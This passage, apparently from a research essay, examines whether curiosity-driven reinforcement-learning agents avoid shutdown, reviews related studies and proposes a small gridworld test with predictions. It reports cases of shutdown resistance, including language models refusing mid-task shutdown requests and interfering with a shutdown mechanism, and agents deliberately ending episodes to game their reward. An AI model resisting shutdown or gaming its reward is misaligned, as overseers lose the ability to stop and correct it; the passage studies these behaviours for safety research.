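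The paper illustrates its explanation with Alice, a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If she treats losing the game as the end of everything, she may be too cautious to try. In fact, losing only means she has to spend time replaying the beginning. This explanation fits the table above, although the researchers counted rooms rather than deaths.

They also found that agents can stay alive without avoiding danger. Agents that received both the game's rewards and the bonus often collected all the rewards they could reliably get, then kept playing with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or running between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Several spikes in the bonus also coincided with losing a life. The bonus therefore rewards surviving near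 danger, and sometimes rewards dying.

### Behaviours that come and go

A single measurement at the end of training could miss most of what a curious agent does. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid on prediction error for 100,000 episodes each, and saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes.

The arm first pushed two cubes around. By about episode 25,000 it could reliably pick one up, and around 40,000 it began carrying objects out of its workspace. Around 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after about 80,000 it started trying to move both at once. The humanoid learned to balance, then to stumble, swing its arms and sit down. It went back to walking around episode 55,000, and after about 70,000 it returned to some of its earlier balancing with variations. Most behaviours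 lasted for a while, then gave way to others as the bonus shifted. Saved copies from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 still helped a new agent learn to lift a cube about as well as a set of hand-designed rewards did.

The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning not to fall. The simulation ended the episode whenever the robot's hip tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, and the bonus was never negative, so each extra step could only add reward. Groth and colleagues acknowledge this and describe avoiding death as a natural by-product of curiosity with a positive reward. A robot given a constant reward of 1 per step would have had the same reason to stay upright, so the result doesn't show that the humanoid balanced in order to find new things. The arm's episodes always ran for 400 steps, so they provide no evidence about survival.

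### Agents that avoid surprise

If curiosity explained survival in these games, we might expect agents with the opposite motive to die sooner. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) tested such agents in *SMiRL*. The agents' reward is the state-entropy bonus with its sign reversed, and the record of visits resets each episode. In most versions, the agent can see the statistics that determine the reward.

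In a small version of Tetris, the surprise-minimising agents learned to play without dying, because a losing board is unusual and a low, tidy stack of blocks is familiar. Agents trained on two curiosity bonuses built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse. The difference was clearer for a humanoid sliding towards a cliff. The surprise-minimiser braced itself against the ground and stayed on the edge, while the curious agents learned to jump off.

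These results are compatible with the Atari study if curiosity's effect on survival depends on the environment. In Breakout, an agent reaches unfamiliar screens by continuing to play, while at the cliff the unfamiliar event is falling. Tetris produces disorder with little help from the player. A novelty-seeking agent visited states hardly more varied than those a random player visited, so it didn't need to play well to see new things.

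Restarting had the opposite effect on surprise-minimising agents. In Doom, a shooting game, they learned to end episodes as soon as possible because each new episode began somewhere familiar. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training to stop this. In Tetris, the agents piled pieces into a single tower to lose quickly, until the researchers let the episode continue after a lost game. The familiar start led curious agents to stay alive and surprise-minimising agents to die, without either needing to value its own operation.

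### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work measures instrumental behaviour more directly, though usually in agents with other kinds of reward. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, come closest to measuring option-keeping when the bonus changes as the agent learns. They compared adults, children and trained agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players collect materials and build tools. One reward for the agents favoured varied states and another favoured novelty. The researchers trained 13 agents on each reward for a million steps.

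Empowerment rose steadily throughout training in every group, whereas the variety of states visited rose quickly and then levelled off. Lidayan and colleagues calculate empowerment from the transitions a player has experienced, treat untried actions as giving almost no control, and add up the result over all states. The total can therefore rise simply because the player has tried more things, so the increase does not show that curious agents come to seek control. Showing that an agent seeks options would require checking whether it prefers states with high empowerment when it has a choice. The agents also had no off switch, so the study could not test whether they would avoid being switched off.

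Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) did give agents a choice about how long to keep running. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the work, they trained agents in gridworlds with buttons that made the game last longer. They wanted the agents to be neutral about the length of the game, and measured neutrality by

$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l),$$

where L is the length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always extends the game scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible score while still doing their task well.

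The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, which suggests that an agent earns less for choosing a history length it has chosen before. If so, the reward depends on the agent's past much as a count bonus does, except that it counts lifespans instead of places visited. It would be an example of a changing reward that removes a preference for staying switched on.

Most recent shutdown tests concern language models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) converts recordings of AI agents at work into tests by inserting a shutdown request partway through a task. Its six scenarios resemble interruptions in real deployments. Agents that refused gave reasons that included the importance of the task and doubts about whether the request was properly authorized. Neither reason is obviously connected to novelty.

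*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises two earlier results. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Both studies measured shutdown avoidance after reinforcement learning, but human approval is a different reward from an exploration bonus.

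Researchers can calculate power directly for smaller agents. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) mentions POWERplay, a 2022 toolkit that measures power in reinforcement-learning environments, including some with several agents. He says that researchers have measured power-seeking in this sense only in gridworlds, and he considers it an open question whether frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. None of the experiments described here combines a curiosity bonus with permanent shutdown, though such an experiment may exist.

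### A test at the fork

Such an experiment would be cheap, because the world can be small enough to solve exactly. The design and predictions below are original.

1. The agent starts at a fork with six buttons. Three open the doors to rooms a, b and c, and the other three all lead to one shutdown state. The rooms connect to each other, but nothing leads back to the fork.
2. Every episode lasts 200 steps, including any steps spent in shutdown, and the agent gets no signal that an episode has ended. At γ = 0.9, rewards more than 200 steps away are worth almost nothing, so the time limit hardly affects the best plan.
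3. Shutdown and the three rooms have the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, in each of the 24 possible orders. The bonus is the weight divided by √N. The shutdown state keeps paying and counting, as terminal states keep paying in Turner and colleagues' model.
4. Some agents train on the live bonus and can see the visit counts. Others train on a frozen bonus, with the counts fixed at their starting values. A third group gets no reward.
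5. The record resets at the start of each episode, either to zero or to 25 visits for each room and none for shutdown. In a separate set of runs, the record carries over from one episode to the next.
6. After every 100 training episodes, the experimenter saves a copy of the agent, switches off its learning and runs it from the fork 20 times.

With 20 random seeds for each order, every combination of bonus and record needs 480 trained agents. The extra off buttons ensure that an agent pressing buttons at random avoids shutdown only half the time. With only one off button, it would avoid shutdown 75% of the time, the same rate expected from a fixed reward.

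The table shows how many of the 24 orders should keep an optimal agent out of shutdown.

| Bonus | Every place is new | 25 earlier visits to each room |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18 | 0 |
| Live | 18 | 6 |
| None | No preference | No preference |

When every place is new, the frozen bonus is a fixed reward with the values 1 to 4, so this group checks whether training works. The live bonus gives the same count here and differs only once the rooms are familiar. The frozen bonus then makes the best room worth at most 0.78 per step, while shutdown is worth at least 1. An agent with the live bonus accounts for shutdown becoming familiar too, so it stays on if shutdown has the lowest weight.

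The test can also apply the reward swaps from Krakovna and Kramar's proof one at a time. With new places, any of the three swaps turns an order that favours shutdown into one that favours a room. With familiar rooms and the live bonus, only the swap with the lowest-weighted room does so. The eighteen orders that favour shutdown then map to the same six that favour a room, so the counting argument fails.

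If the agent's record of visits carries over between episodes, the average time it spends in shutdown is misleading. Shutdown lasts only until the next episode, and a place becomes less rewarding after the agent has spent 200 steps there. In the long run, the agent should divide its time in proportion to the squares of the weights. It would spend about 3%, 13%, 30% or 53% of its time in shutdown, depending on whether shutdown has a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The average is 25%, the same as if the agent always shut down in six of the 24 orders and never in the other 18, so the experimenter has to report each order separately.

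The test is worth repeating with a shutdown state that gives no reward. The agent should then keep running in all 24 orders with either live or frozen bonuses, because the rooms always give some reward. To measure option-keeping separately from survival, one can replace the shutdown state with the storeroom from the earlier example, where the frozen-bonus and foreseeing planners made opposite choices.

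### What could go wrong

Each of the following could make an agent look as if it valued staying on, or hide the fact that it did.

- The end of an episode may leak reward. To check, pay a constant 1 per step while the agent runs and nothing after shutdown. If this produces the same behaviour as a live bonus under the same ending rule, novelty isn't needed to explain it. Changing the constant to −1 should send the agent to the shutdown state, like an optimal agent described in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024).
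- Restarts may act as a penalty. In a version where the agent comes back to life, the experimenter can start each new life in an unfamiliar building. If the agent then stops avoiding death, it was avoiding the familiar start. Avoidance that weakens as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.999 points the same way.
- The agent may explore too little. An agent that has never entered the room with weight 4 cannot learn to prefer it. This shows in a log of how often the agent entered each place, and in the frozen-bonus group with new places, which will fall short of 18 orders.
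- The untrained network may favour one button. The group without rewards will then depart from 50%, and so will the others at the start of training. If the experimenter changes which button leads where between runs, a biased agent will keep choosing the same button and end up in different places.
- Rescaling may stop the bonus from fading. Both papers by Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the returns vary. The experimenter should log the bonus before and after this step.

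*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* counts a policy as not resisting shutdown if the agent eventually shuts down, even after resisting for a while. A shutdown rate measured at the end of each episode would also miss this delay if doors lead back to the fork and the agent visits the rooms before shutting down. The log should therefore include the step at which the agent shut down.

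### Reading the results

The results would support a general tendency to avoid shutdown if agents with live bonuses avoid it in more than half of the orders, even when the rooms are familiar. The result would also have to hold for other bonus formulas, layouts and discount factors. Avoidance that is common while the rooms are new but becomes rare as they grow familiar would count against a general tendency.

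In the exact solution for familiar rooms, only 6 of the 24 permutations favour staying on. So the claim that most permutations of a live bonus favour staying on fails at this fork if the shutdown state keeps giving a novelty bonus. If the bonus stops at shutdown, all 24 favour staying on. Anyone who reports a result from such a test therefore needs to say whether the bonus continues after shutdown.

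The experiment would show whether trained agents follow these calculations. When the rooms are familiar and payments continue after shutdown, a live-bonus agent that stays on in about 6 of the 24 orders behaves as if it foresees how its bonus will change. An agent that shuts down in all 24 behaves like a frozen-bonus planner. An agent that stays on in 18 or more may have learned something simpler than the bonus, such as a habit of going through doors, which the experimenter could check by adding a door that leads to the shutdown state.
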